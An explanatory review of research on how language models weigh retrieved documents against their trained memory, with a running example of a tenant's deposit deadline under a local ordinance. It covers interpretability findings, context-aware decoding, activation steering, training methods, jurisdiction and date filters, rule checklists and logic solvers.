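$$S(\pi) = \pi S_{\text{right}} + (1 - \pi) S_{\text{wrong}}$$

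where $S_{\text{right}}$ and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ are its average scores with right and wrong text. On the researchers' test, Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary prompt scored 55.7 with right text and −19.1 with wrong text, on a scale where 100 is perfect. It would therefore score about 48 in a collection where 90% of the text is right, but slightly below zero where only 25% is. A system that knows $\pi$ can switch to whichever approach does best at that level, so in principle it never does worse than a fixed rule.

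Whether the model should follow the supplied text depends on how reliable the text and the model's memory are in that setting. The examples here use invented numbers and assume that errors in the two are independent. Suppose text from a town's document collection is right 95% of the time and the model's memory of the town's rules is right 20% of the time. Only the text is right in 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, of cases, and only the memory is right in 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. When just one of them is right, it is the text 76 times out of 77. If the system instead searches the open web for well-known facts, the text might be right 60% of the time and the memory 90%. Only the text is then right in 6% of cases and only the memory in 36%, so the model should usually rely on its memory when the two disagree.

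The size of a disagreement between a model's own knowledge and the supplied text doesn't show which is right. Pham and Tran tested a method that pushes the model harder towards the text as the disagreement grows. On questions Llama could answer unaided, it gave wrong answers for 70% of the false contexts with this method, compared with 20% with ordinary prompting.

Their own system prompts the model several times to write down facts from its training and checks which statements recur. A small trained network estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The model then gives one answer from the text and one from its training, and another trained component chooses between them or declines to answer. The operator supplies $\pi$, which shifts the odds for or against the text. The text was right in a quarter of the components' training cases, which is odds of 1:3. If the components gave the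 text's answer a 50% chance of being right and the operator set $\pi$ to 95%, or odds of 19:1, the odds would rise 57-fold and the chance would rise to about 98%.

With Qwen3.5-35B, the system scored 45.3 on the researchers' main test, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative. On questions the model could answer unaided, it answered correctly for 67.0% of false contexts, up from 8.2% with ordinary prompting.

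However, the system did badly on the test closest to the tenant's question. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, it scored 2.0, while the same model with an ordinary prompt scored 11.4. The model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, so giving them weight mostly added errors. Raising $\pi$ to 99% brought the score to 8.8, still below ordinary prompting. Pham and Tran had predicted that the advantage would disappear when the model lacked the relevant knowledge, as with local law.

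For a town's ordinances or a company's handbook, following the documents seems the better default if someone checks their dates and coverage. The operator can estimate $\pi$ by checking a sample of fetched passages against the official rules. If many are repealed or from the wrong place, fixing the collection will probably help more than having the model guess which passages are unreliable.

When an assistant searches the open web, nobody has vetted the pages for it, and its training may have covered the subject well. Weighing the pages against that training makes more sense there, especially for medical or scientific claims that don't vary from place to place. A research tool for lawyers could reasonably show both accounts even when it favours one, because lawyers can look up the authorities and often need to know that the accounts conflict.

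If an assistant warned tenants whenever a document conflicted with its memory, it would attach a warning to every local exception in the collection, and tenants would soon ignore the warnings. It would be more useful to warn them about a specific problem, such as an ordinance with no effective date, a different town's name in the heading, or a state law that may forbid shorter limits.

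## Making a model give the supplied text more weight

An operator who has checked the dates and coverage of the town's ordinances will want the housing assistant to follow them, even though the model's training favors 30 days. Researchers have tried to make models follow supplied text by instructing them to, adjusting the scores they use to pick each word, altering their internal activity, and training them further. Several of these methods are based on an idea about what happens inside a model when the text conflicts with what it learned in training.

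### How memory and text compete inside a model

Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which move information between words, and a feed-forward layer (also called a multi-layer perceptron), which helps the model recall facts. Both seem to be involved in knowledge conflicts.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" and switched off parts of the network. When GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, was answering from memory, blocking the flow of information from the false capital to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, made the remembered capital more likely. Blocking the flow from the country's name in the same sentence made it less likely. So the model was taking the false answer from the capital named in the prompt and using the country's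 name to retrieve the true one.

In the later layers, some attention heads carried mainly the remembered answer and others mainly the answer in the text. Jin and colleagues call these memory heads and context heads. To test whether they drive the choice, the researchers removed the main heads of each kind in turn. Across eight older models, the text's answer made up 50.3% of responses with all heads in place, and the remembered answer 49.7%. Removing the main memory heads raised the text's share to 88.8%, and removing the main context heads raised the remembered answer's share to 93.7%.

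The method has less effect on questions harder than naming a capital. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, tested it on four newer models with NQ-Swap, the set of real passages with swapped answers. The share of responses that gave only the text's answer rose by 1.7 to 14.8 percentage points.

Removing memory heads might also fail when a second passage agrees with the model's memory. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one sentence with the true capital and one with a false capital, it chose the true one 97.6% of the time, copying it from the first sentence instead of recalling it. A general tenants' guide that mentions 30 days could have the same effect, because the context heads would then supply the usual rule too.

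Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, attribute more of the problem to the feed-forward layers. They used the logit lens, which treats a layer's output as if it were the final layer's and reads off the top-ranked answer. In 282 of 500 conflict cases, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final answer. In 128 of those, it stayed first until the last layer. Ma and colleagues think that attention copies the answer from the text and that certain late feed-forward layers then overwrite it with a memorized answer.

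That is hard to reconcile with the earlier work, because Jin and colleagues also switched off late feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL and saw little or no effect. Differences in the models or the passages could explain the disagreement. The logit lens also shows only that an answer stopped ranking first, not which component was responsible.

*SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the late layers of Qwen3-1.7B, an average of about 62% of feed-forward neurons responded differently depending on whether the text or the model's memory was right, compared with under 1% in the early layers. This favours the feed-forward account, but it is also a correlation. The causal evidence is better for the attention heads, although it comes from older models and very short prompts.

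### Telling the model to use only the document

An operator can use an instruction such as "Answer only from the ordinance below" with any commercial model, because it requires no access to the model's weights or scores. This may be enough for simple questions. The five models Jeripity Venkata tested followed such an instruction every time when they only had to repeat a name, but GPT-5.2 did less well in Sun and colleagues' tests, which often required some inference.

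More elaborate prompts give uneven results, at least in small models. While developing FaithfulRAG, Zhang and colleagues compared several on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One prompt presents the passage as a narrator's statement and asks what the narrator thinks rather than what is true. It raised accuracy on altered SQuAD passages by 2 to 4 points in all three models.

A role-playing prompt had much larger effects in both directions. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, from 78.7% to 86.7%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 67.8% to 35.9%, because the model often refused to answer.

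On SQuAD, prompts to stick to the text mostly replaced errors from keeping the learned answer with misreadings of the text. The prompts worked better on MuSiQue, where errors from keeping the learned answer fell from 13.6% to 9% and misreadings rose only from 5.2% to 6.4%.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning isn't a dependable fix. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, Llama averaged 64.8% across the study's four datasets, slightly below its 67.0% average with a plain prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning made the model rely less on passages that contradicted it.

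Evidence on prompting for legal rules is more limited. The hint in the study of China's Civil Code had uneven effects, and those models were recalling the provisions from memory. For a tenant's question, it may help to ask "Under this ordinance, what is the last day?" instead of "What is the last day?", a change similar to the narrator prompt. Any instruction to trust the document also makes a bad document more harmful, as the news test with planted answers showed.

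### Comparing the facts before answering

FaithfulRAG uses a sequence of prompts and searches and leaves the model unchanged. It is based on the idea that a model told to suppress its knowledge may read the text less carefully, so it prompts the model to state that knowledge and compares it with the text.

For the deposit question, the system would first have the model write, from memory, a short account of what someone needs to know to answer it. The model breaks this account into separate facts, such as "Landlords have 30 days to return a deposit." The system then splits the ordinance into chunks and selects those closest in meaning to these facts. The selection should include the clause with the 14-day limit. The model drafts an answer from the selected chunks, judges whether they are enough, and brings in more of the ordinance if they aren't. It then reasons through the combined text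 to reach a final answer.

With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on altered passages from 69.5% to 86.3% on SQuAD and from 67.8% to 79.9% on MuSiQue. Accuracy on unaltered SQuAD passages, where there was no conflict, also rose slightly, from 95.2% to 96.6%. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, simpler prompts did slightly better on two of the four datasets.

An operator could use the same steps with a commercial model, though each question would require several calls. But Zhang and colleagues tested the system on facts and short inferences, and a local rule could cause problems at the selection step, which looks for chunks that resemble what the model learned in training. If the ordinance starts the 14 days only when the tenant gives a forwarding address, and the rule the model learned has no such condition, the search might miss it. The model would then have to detect that something was missing.

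The tests also provide little evidence of whether a model can resist bad text. For altered passages, the researchers marked an answer correct if it matched the passage, even when the passage was false. RealtimeQA is a partial exception because some of its passages are irrelevant to the question. Llama's accuracy on it rose from 67.3% to 81.4%.

### Subtracting the answer the model would have given anyway

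*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced context-aware decoding, which changes how a model picks each token. A model gives every candidate token a score called a logit. It then converts these scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{logit}}$, so a candidate whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

Context-aware decoding runs the model twice at every step, once with the supplied text and once without it, and combines the scores:

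$$\text{score}(y) = (1 + \alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid \text{text, question}) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid \text{question})$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the adjustment, and at zero the model behaves as usual. Suppose a model is choosing between only two answers to the deposit question, and treat each answer as a single token. These are invented scores:

| Answer | Score with the ordinance | Score without it | Probability at α = 0 | Probability at α = 0.5 |
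|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.0 | 4.0 | 62% | 22% |
| 14 days | 1.5 | 0 | 38% | 78% |

The ordinance lowers the model's score for 30 days by 2 points and raises its score for 14 days by 1.5, but 30 days still scores higher because it started 4 points ahead. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula extends each of these changes by half. The score for 30 days becomes 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 4.0 = 1.0, and the score for 14 days becomes 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0 = 2.25. Any $\alpha$ above about 0.14 puts 14 days ahead.

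With $\alpha$ set to 1, Shi and colleagues raised the share of LLaMA 30B's NQ-Swap answers that matched the altered text from 9.6% to 37.7%. FLAN-T5 11B, which had already been trained to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%. On the same kind of questions with unaltered passages, FLAN-T5's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

The closest test of a rule was MemoTrap, a set of instructions to end familiar phrases in unusual ways. In one example, the model must write a quote that begins "Better late than" and ends in the word "early". LLaMA 30B followed 25.8% of these instructions with ordinary decoding and 50.6% with the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, it wrote the familiar ending or something else wrong about half the time.

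Newer models have less to gain from context-aware decoding because they follow a single passage more readily. When Zhang and colleagues compared it with FaithfulRAG, context-aware decoding raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on altered SQuAD passages from 69.5% to 71.2% and lowered a Mistral model's from 67.2% to 66.9%.

### When the adjustment picks the wrong number

The formula raises the score of any answer the text has made more likely, including wrong ones. Suppose the ordinance also gives landlords 10 days to send an itemized list of deductions. Without the ordinance, the model would almost never answer 10 days, so say its score is −3.0. With the ordinance, the score rises to 1.0 because the number appears in the text. Ordinary decoding now gives 30 days a 51% chance, 14 days 31% and 10 days 19%. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the score for 10 days becomes 1.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 3.0, or 3.0, and the chances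 become 8%, 29% and 62%. The usual 30 days is now unlikely, but the most likely answer is the ordinance's deadline for the itemized list instead of the correct 14 days.

Errors in real tests follow a similar pattern. In FaithfulRAG's error analysis, a decoding method made models keep their learned answer less often, but misreadings increased by more, so total errors rose on both datasets. On SQuAD, the rate of kept learned answers fell from 16.4% to 9%, while misreadings rose from 7.1% to 16.4%. On MuSiQue, kept answers fell from 13.6% to 7.3%, and misreadings rose from 5.2% to 14.3%.

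The formula also can't detect whether the text is right. If the search fetched the next town's ordinance and its 45-day limit had the same scores as the 14-day limit in the table, the model would answer 45 days with the same 78% probability. Irrelevant text should do less harm because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the formula leaves the scores unchanged if the text does.

Every token takes two runs of the model, and the operator needs the model's full scores and control over how it picks each token, which generally means running an open model. Later versions try to do less harm when there is no conflict. AdaCAD varies $\alpha$ with the size of the disagreement between the two runs, and *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to avoid making such cases worse. However, Pham and Tran's results showed that a larger disagreement isn't always a reason to give the supplied text more weight.

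### Hiding only the words that the model neglects

Context-aware decoding removes the whole document in its second run. CoDA, the method Zhang and colleagues designed to counter overshadowing, instead hides particular words in the prompt and looks for ones that have too little influence on the answer. In a tenant's question, one such word might be the name of the town.

Once CoDA has identified the words, it scores each answer by how much they raise its probability:

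$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log p(y \mid \text{prompt with words hidden})$$

If "30 days" has a probability of 60% with or without the town's name, its score is zero. If "14 days" rises from 5% to 20% when the name is visible, its score is $\log 4$, or about 1.4, so CoDA selects it. To avoid promoting nonsense, CoDA considers only candidates with at least a hundredth of the leading candidate's probability. It adjusts separately for candidates that pass this threshold only when the words are visible.

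CoDA roughly tripled Llama 2's score on NQ-Swap. Context-aware decoding raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score by a similar factor, from 11.7% to 36.7%. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the two methods directly, so we can't tell which is better. On MemoTrap's proverbs, CoDA raised Llama 2's score from 28.8% to 41.9%.

CoDA can also help when there is no document, as long as the model's weights contain the rarer answer. It raised Llama 2's score from 41.4% to 65.0% on one part of the researchers' own overshadowing test and from 20.8% to 46.8% on another. But it works less well as the ratio of common to rare statements grows, so it may work poorly for a town's rule that differs from a national norm. It needs the same access as context-aware decoding and offers no more protection against a false document.

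### Steering the model's internal activity

Instead of adjusting the final scores, an operator can change the numbers inside the network while the model is running. Researchers call this activation steering. If $h$ is the model's internal representation at some layer and $v$ is a direction associated with relying on memory, the steered representation is

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards memory and a negative one towards the text.

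Lou and colleagues tested whether one such direction works across different types of conflict. They gave the model questions such as "What is the capital of France?" alone, and again after a sentence that named Lyon. They averaged the model's activity at the end of each kind of prompt, found the layer where the two averages differed most in direction, and subtracted one from the other to get $v$. They learned the direction from NQ-Swap and used it on other tasks without refitting.

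The table shows percentage scores before and after steering. RGB gives the model retrieved passages containing deliberately false answers and counts those answers as correct. IFEval and FollowBench test whether the model follows instructions on things such as length, format and words to include or avoid.

| Model | NQ-Swap | RGB | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4 → 55.5 | 62.0 → 82.0 | 33.6 → 35.0 | 14.5 → 14.9 |
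| Qwen3 8B | 36.7 → 56.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 | 15.7 → 18.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.6 → 65.4 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 29.2 → 30.5 | 16.1 → 17.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.8 → 60.2 | 81.0 → 86.0 | 25.1 → 29.4 | 14.9 → 15.9 |

The direction clearly carries over to other false facts in retrieved passages. The gains on rules are much smaller, between 0.4 and 4.3 points, and these rules concern the form of an answer, such as writing fewer than 100 words. Rules like that rarely conflict with what the model believes about the world, so the results can't show whether steering would help with a local deadline.

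The paper also doesn't make clear whether the researchers pushed the model towards its memory or towards the text on the tasks beyond simple factual conflicts. It defines a positive $\alpha$ as favouring memory, but an appendix examines errors on these tasks that a positive $\alpha$ corrected. If the researchers pushed the model towards memory there, the gains can't be evidence that it relied more on the text.

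Steering towards the text reduced accuracy even when there was no conflict. On four sets of questions that Llama had answered correctly without any contradicting text, it got between 8% and 15% wrong after steering.

Adding evidence to the prompt worked at least as well as steering. When Lou and colleagues raised the strength of the contextual evidence from 1 to 8 on their scale, Llama gave the text's answer 73.5% of the time without steering, up from 49.4%. Steering added only 1.3 points at strength 8. An operator can strengthen the evidence without changing the model's weights, for example by supplying both the ordinance and the town's guide to it.

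*To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) found that making a model copy took a smaller push than making it recall. In three models of 1 or 2 billion parameters, a push of strength 3 was enough to induce copying, and it worked at several places in the input. Restoring recall took a strength of 30, worked only at the words that named the false answer, and made the output less fluent. At a strength of 100, the output collapsed whether the push was toward copying or recall.

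Steering the model to copy took a smaller push than steering it to recall, but it succeeded less often. On PopQA, Gemma 2 2B copied the false answer at most 34% of the time when steered to copy, and gave the remembered answer up to 66% of the time when steered to recall.

The copying test was also odd because its texts only mentioned the false answer, for example in a line about official logs including an entry for it. A careful reader wouldn't have copied it. This suggests that if an operator gets a model to give the text more weight, the model may take a number from a passage that doesn't answer the tenant's question.

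CoRect, from Ma and colleagues, makes a different correction for each answer. It compares runs with and without the text to estimate which token the text supports, then finds the feed-forward layers that lower that token's score and offsets the drop. If one layer lowers the score for "14" by 0.8, a correction strength of 1 cancels the drop and a strength of 1.5 turns it into a rise of 0.4. The operator doesn't need to know the right answer, but if the text is wrong, CoRect will raise the wrong token's score.

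Ma and colleagues report that CoRect made answers and summaries more faithful than rival methods did. Li and colleagues tested it on six question-answering datasets, where it raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score from 56.0 with ordinary retrieval to 60.8 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 75.1 to 61.0. They were comparing CoRect with their own method and may not have found CoRect's best settings. Even so, the 14-point drop suggests that an operator would have to retune CoRect for each model.

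Some researchers steer much narrower features of the network. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), strengthening one feature in Llama 3.1 8B led the model to leave out ages and times that its source didn't support. Other features became active only as the model wrote an unsupported detail or afterwards, too late to prevent the error. All these methods need access to the model's activations, so operators can't use them on models they reach only through a vendor's service.

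### Training a model to use the text

Further training can build a preference for the supplied text into the weights, so the finished assistant needs no extra runs. In preference training, developers show the model two answers to the same prompt and adjust the weights to favour one. For the town's ordinance, the preferred answer would be "14 days" and the other "30 days". Context-DPO uses this method to train models to follow the supplied text. A model trained only on pairs where the text is right may learn to follow any text, even when it is wrong.

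*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which is designed to teach a model both to follow retrieved text and to resist it. For each training question, the model first answers from memory. It then debates the retrieved passage with a stronger model that criticizes its answers, while a third model decides when to stop. Huang and colleagues label each case by whether the passage, the model's memory or both supported the correct answer, and drop cases where neither did. They also collect the wrong answers from the debate, including those the model switched to after answering correctly.

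For a correct answer $y^+$ and a wrong one $y^-$, the core of the training objective is

$$L = -\log p(y^+) - \lambda \log\left(1 - p(y^-)\right)$$

Training minimizes $L$. The first term shrinks as the correct answer becomes more likely, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, shrinks as the wrong answer becomes less likely. If the model gives "30 days" a probability of 0.6 when the right answer is 14 days, the second term adds $0.92\lambda$. At a probability of 0.1, it adds only $0.11\lambda$. In practice, TRACE applies these penalties to each token in turn.

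As a side effect, this kind of training made models start the right answer but stop too soon, with replies such as "Fort Dear" and "Consor", so Huang and colleagues added a penalty for ending early. A similar fault could matter for a deposit rule if the model wrote "14 days" but left out the event that starts the 14-day period.

Huang and colleagues report that TRACE made models more resistant to misleading passages while preserving their use of correct ones. The debates take place only during training, so the finished assistant answers in a single run. The operator must be able to train the model's weights and needs training questions with known answers. In those questions, a passage that contradicts a well-known fact is usually wrong, so a model could learn to distrust surprising text, including an unusual ordinance.

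SPARK, the method from Li and colleagues, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small control to each feed-forward layer. The control uses the model's current state to choose a number between 0 and 2, then multiplies the layer's contribution by it. A number below 1 weakens the influence of the layer's stored knowledge, and a number above 1 strengthens it, which could help when the supplied text is poor. Li and colleagues trained the controls by reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to a question, and training makes the ones that match the reference answer and the required format more likely.

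The results depended heavily on model size. Over the six question-answering datasets, SPARK raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score from 56.0 with ordinary retrieval to 67.0, but Qwen3-8B's only from 75.1 to 75.9. On three of the datasets, the smaller model averaged 59.9 with ordinary retrieval, 65.2 after training that rewarded only the correct format, and 69.1 with the full method. More than half of that gain therefore came from learning to format its answers correctly, which has little to do with knowledge conflicts.

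ConFiQA tests models on questions where the supplied text conflicts with what they learned in training. SPARK raised Qwen3-8B's scores on its three parts from 18.5 to 21.1, from 21.3 to 30.3 and from 27.2 to 28.6. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers lowered them to 7.8, 11.7 and 12.6. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its past customer questions could therefore make it worse at following a document that contradicts what it learned earlier. SPARK also did less damage to general knowledge. Qwen3-1.7B lost 1.2 points on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, after SPARK and 5.1 points after full fine-tuning.

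Ye and colleagues also left the main model unchanged and trained a small addition. Their system estimates how closely the passage matches the question, whether the two are factually consistent, and whether the model could answer unaided. It feeds these estimates to the model as a few learned tokens at the start of the prompt. With this system, misleading passages displaced correct memories 29.3 points less often than with ordinary prompting, and good passages filled gaps in the model's knowledge 21.4 points more often.

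The component that checks consistency was trained on true statements and false versions of them, drawn from a general database of facts. It could therefore treat a valid exception, such as a statement that landlords have 14 days, as a false version of the 30-day rule. The tests used factual questions, so they wouldn't have revealed this error.

A town could train a model on rules directly, but using its own ordinances would be risky. If the limit were 14 days in every example, the model might memorize that number and keep answering 14 after the council changed the limit to 21. Training on invented limits that vary between examples would avoid this, because the model could answer correctly only by reading the supplied ordinance. Some examples should also supply another town's ordinance, with a correct answer that points out the mismatch.

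## Turning local rules into filters, checklists and code

An operator who reaches a model only through a vendor's service can't retrain it or change its internal activity, but can still change the steps around it. The system can divide the job into smaller steps, each with a result that a program or a person can inspect. For a tenant who left on 20 March, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Result for the tenant | Error it can prevent | Error it can miss |
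|---|---|---|---|
| Establish place and date | The town, and 20 March | An answer for the whole state | A postal address that names the next town |
| Fetch only rules in force there | The ordinance as it stood that day | A repealed or neighbouring limit | A court ruling that narrows the ordinance |
| Write out the condition, outcome and exceptions | 14 days from leaving, once the landlord has a forwarding address | A forgotten condition | 30 written in place of 14 |
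| Apply the rule to the facts | 3 April | A miscounted date | A wrong move-out date |
| Check the answer against the rule | 3 April passes and 19 April fails | A slip back to 30 days | Any mistake in the written rule |

Errors in one step carry into later steps. If each of the five steps were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the final answer would be right only about 90% of the time. Splitting the job is worthwhile only if it removes more errors than the extra steps add.

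### Filtering by place and date

A system that ranks passages by their resemblance to the question can easily confuse similar ordinances from two towns. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes a filter that runs before the ranking. It keeps a document only if it applies in the right jurisdiction, was in force at the right time, hasn't been superseded and comes from an authoritative enough source. If no document passes, the system reports that it doesn't have a sufficient basis to answer.

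In *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe their own commercial system, DeepKnown. It filters Chinese government and company documents in this way. When a document enters the collection, a model extracts its issuer, dates, region and the people it covers, and human reviewers check the result. On 200 questions over about 73,000 documents, DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100 and Google's hosted search service scored 88.1.

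The two systems also used different models, indexes and answer formats, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filters contributed. Up to 4 of the 9.6 points come from eight questions on which Google's service returned nothing or cited no source. In seven other cases it cited documents but gave the wrong answer. It said one Shenzhen district pays certain doctoral graduates an allowance of 80,000 yuan, but the rule sets it at 200,000.

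A strict filter can hide the right document if someone has recorded its region or date wrongly. DeepKnown therefore excludes documents only when its confidence in these details is high, and relaxes the filters one at a time if too little evidence is left. For deposits, relaxing the place filter could bring back the next town's 45-day limit, so declining to answer would be safer.

Filtering by date can work very well when past versions of the law are stored. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, the study of French tax law, reports that models using its date-aware search scored less than a percentage point below the 99.1% accuracy they reached when given the right version directly.

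A date filter can find the right clause but miss a transitional rule that suspends it. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, gives an example from South Korea, which changed its definition of a small or medium-sized company in 2015. A provision in the addenda to the amending decree let firms that had qualified under the old definition keep their status until 31 March 2018. Bae wrote the law as a program and compared its results with listed companies' disclosures of their own status. For the 2015 to 2017 financial years, adding the transitional rule raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%.

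Court rulings are harder to filter, because they can change what an ordinance requires without changing its text. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) recommends that a system either rely on an authoritative record of the change or flag the question for legal interpretation, and never infer the change without saying so.

### A system that compiles the rules first

*Compile, Don't Memorize* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of extraction and checking. Its system, the Context Compilation Architecture, uses an unmodified model in four stages.

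The model first reads the whole document and lists its rules in named slots for what an answer must do, what it must not do, what it must do under certain conditions, and which exact terms it must reproduce. It records each rule with the sentence it came from and a label for whether a program could check it.

The model then writes small Python programs for the rules marked as checkable. For the deposit ordinance, one program might look for a deadline in the answer and compare it with 14 days. The system runs these two stages once per document and reuses the results.

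For each question, the model drafts an answer with both the original document and the list in its prompt, using the list as a checklist. The programs then test the draft. If they find at least two violations, the model gets the draft back with an instruction to fix those violations and change nothing else.

Qi and colleagues tested the system on CL-bench, the benchmark of long, unfamiliar rulebooks where an answer must pass every check. The table shows the share of tasks solved, then the change in percentage points on two of the benchmark's 18 categories.

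| Model | Plain prompt | With compilation | Legal and regulatory tasks | Finance tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.4% | 21.4% | +21.7 | −11.9 |
| GLM-5 | 16.1% | 21.2% | +20.7 | −8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.0% | 17.7% | +27.2 | −8.9 |
| Qwen3-Next | 11.9% | 12.4% | +20.7 | −13.9 |

The gain for Qwen3-Next could easily be chance. Qi and colleagues suggest that this model, which uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time, can't take in both a long checklist and the document. But on legal tasks it gained almost as much as Kimi K2.5, so it evidently could use a checklist there, and losses in other categories cancelled the benefit. All four models got worse at applying the rules of games. For a housing assistant, the legal result matters most, although it is based on only 92 tasks.

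### The checklist did more than the checkers

Qi and colleagues tested which part helped by removing one component at a time with Kimi K2.5. The score fell by 3.07 points without the checklist in the prompt and by 1.28 points without the correction step.

Even that smaller figure may be partly noise. In one version, the programs tested each draft but the system ignored their findings, and the model solved 20.12% of tasks. Without the programs, it solved 19.59%. Ignored findings can't improve an answer, so the half-point difference must come from variation between runs or in the grading.

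The checklist's benefit may also depend on how CL-bench grades answers. The extraction prompt includes a warning that grading often checks for exact strings, and an instruction to collect them. Qi and colleagues attribute much of the checklist's effect to these exact terms. Reproducing a required phrase is useful in an official letter, but it is a different skill from applying a 14-day limit when nearly every other source gives 30 days.

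The correction step runs only when the system finds at least two violations, so an answer about deposits whose only fault was "30 days" would go out uncorrected. The threshold protects good drafts from a single false alarm, but an operator could lower it for deadlines, where one wrong number makes the answer wrong. The system also accepts any non-empty correction without testing it again, so a correction could introduce a new error.

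The full system used about 34,000 tokens per task with Kimi K2.5, compared with 12,000 for a plain prompt. Leaving out the correction step cut the full system's token use by about a third and kept most of the gain.

### Writing a contract before answering

In July 2026, Zhong, Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a simpler method in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. Before answering each CL-bench question, the model writes a private "contract" listing what the document requires of the answer. It then drafts an answer under that contract, marks each obligation as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated, and repairs the draft.

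The method raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.55% to 28.14%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B from 14.14% to 19.42%. With GPT-5.1, the contract alone produced 63% of the gain. Writing the contract after the draft raised the score only to 23.67%, and using a contract from another task lowered it to 19.80%. The contract seems to help mainly when it contains the right rules and is available while the model writes the answer.

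Twelve existing methods, including better search and several kinds of self-checking, added less than a point at best. Zhong and colleagues offer a good explanation, which is that only 23.3% of the behavioral requirements for an answer could be inferred from the user's question, while nearly all could be traced to the document. For instance, a tenant who asks when her deposit is due won't mention a forwarding address.

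Of the requirements that GPT-5.1 still missed, 83% were in the contract it had written, 14.9% were missing from it, and the contract contradicted the other 2%. A model can evidently write down a rule and then fail to follow it, even when no familiar rule competes with it. This is a reason to use ordinary code to check the few things it can check reliably, such as a date.

The two systems suit different users. A contract made for each question can focus on what that question needs, but nobody will have reviewed it. A list that the system compiles once and reuses suits a town better, because a town has few ordinances and many tenants, and the clerk can correct the list before anyone relies on it. Zhong and colleagues warn that their method could over-enforce unsafe or biased local rules. A contract drawn from a repealed ordinance would be as strict as one drawn from the current text.

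### Splitting a rule into elements

*Chain of Logic* (Servantez, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) borrowed the idea of separating a rule's parts from the way lawyers are taught to apply rules. Its prompt labels the rule, the facts and the question, then has the model break the rule into elements and write a logical expression showing how they combine. The model answers each element separately and puts the answers into the expression to get the result.

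One test rule gives a court power over a defendant who lives in the state ($A$), or who has sufficient contacts with the state ($B$) if the claim arises from those contacts ($C$):

$$A \lor (B \land C)$$

If a defendant lives in the state, $A$ is true and the rule is satisfied, whatever the answers to $B$ and $C$. Writing out the expression makes it hard to repeat an error GPT-4 made with a simpler prompt, when it correctly found that a defendant lived in the state but still concluded that the court had no power over him.

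Across three rules and four models, accuracy averaged 79.3%, compared with 75.4% for a plain prompt. GPT-3.5 gained most, rising from 76.3% to 87.0%, while GPT-4 rose only from 90.4% to 92.3%. Current models can do much of this reasoning without a worked example, so the accuracy gain is mainly of historical interest. The written elements are still useful because a reader can see which one failed. But a reader can't tell from them that the whole rule belongs to another town, a problem that didn't arise in the study because Servantez and colleagues supplied the right rule each time.

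### Leaving the inference to a solver

A program can also do the last part of the reasoning. In the May 2026 tax-law study, Kordjamshidi and colleagues had models translate the facts of a case into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. A solver then applied the statute to these facts to get the answer. People had already written the statute in Prolog, so the experiment tested how well models translate facts but not how well they extract rules.

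The cases came from SARA, a public benchmark of 276 yes-or-no claims and 100 tax calculations. To test for contamination, the researchers showed each model a SARA item among reworded copies and asked it to pick the original. After adjusting for any preference for particular answer letters, they estimated contamination at 90 to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and 25 to 29% for GPT-4o.

They then changed numbers in the rules, the cases or both. The table gives accuracy on the yes-or-no claims that require arithmetic.

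| Model and method | Original | New rules | New rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct answer | 98% | 85% | 73% |
| GPT-5, with solver | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, direct answer | 99% | 84% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with solver | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, with solver | 92% | 91% | 80% |

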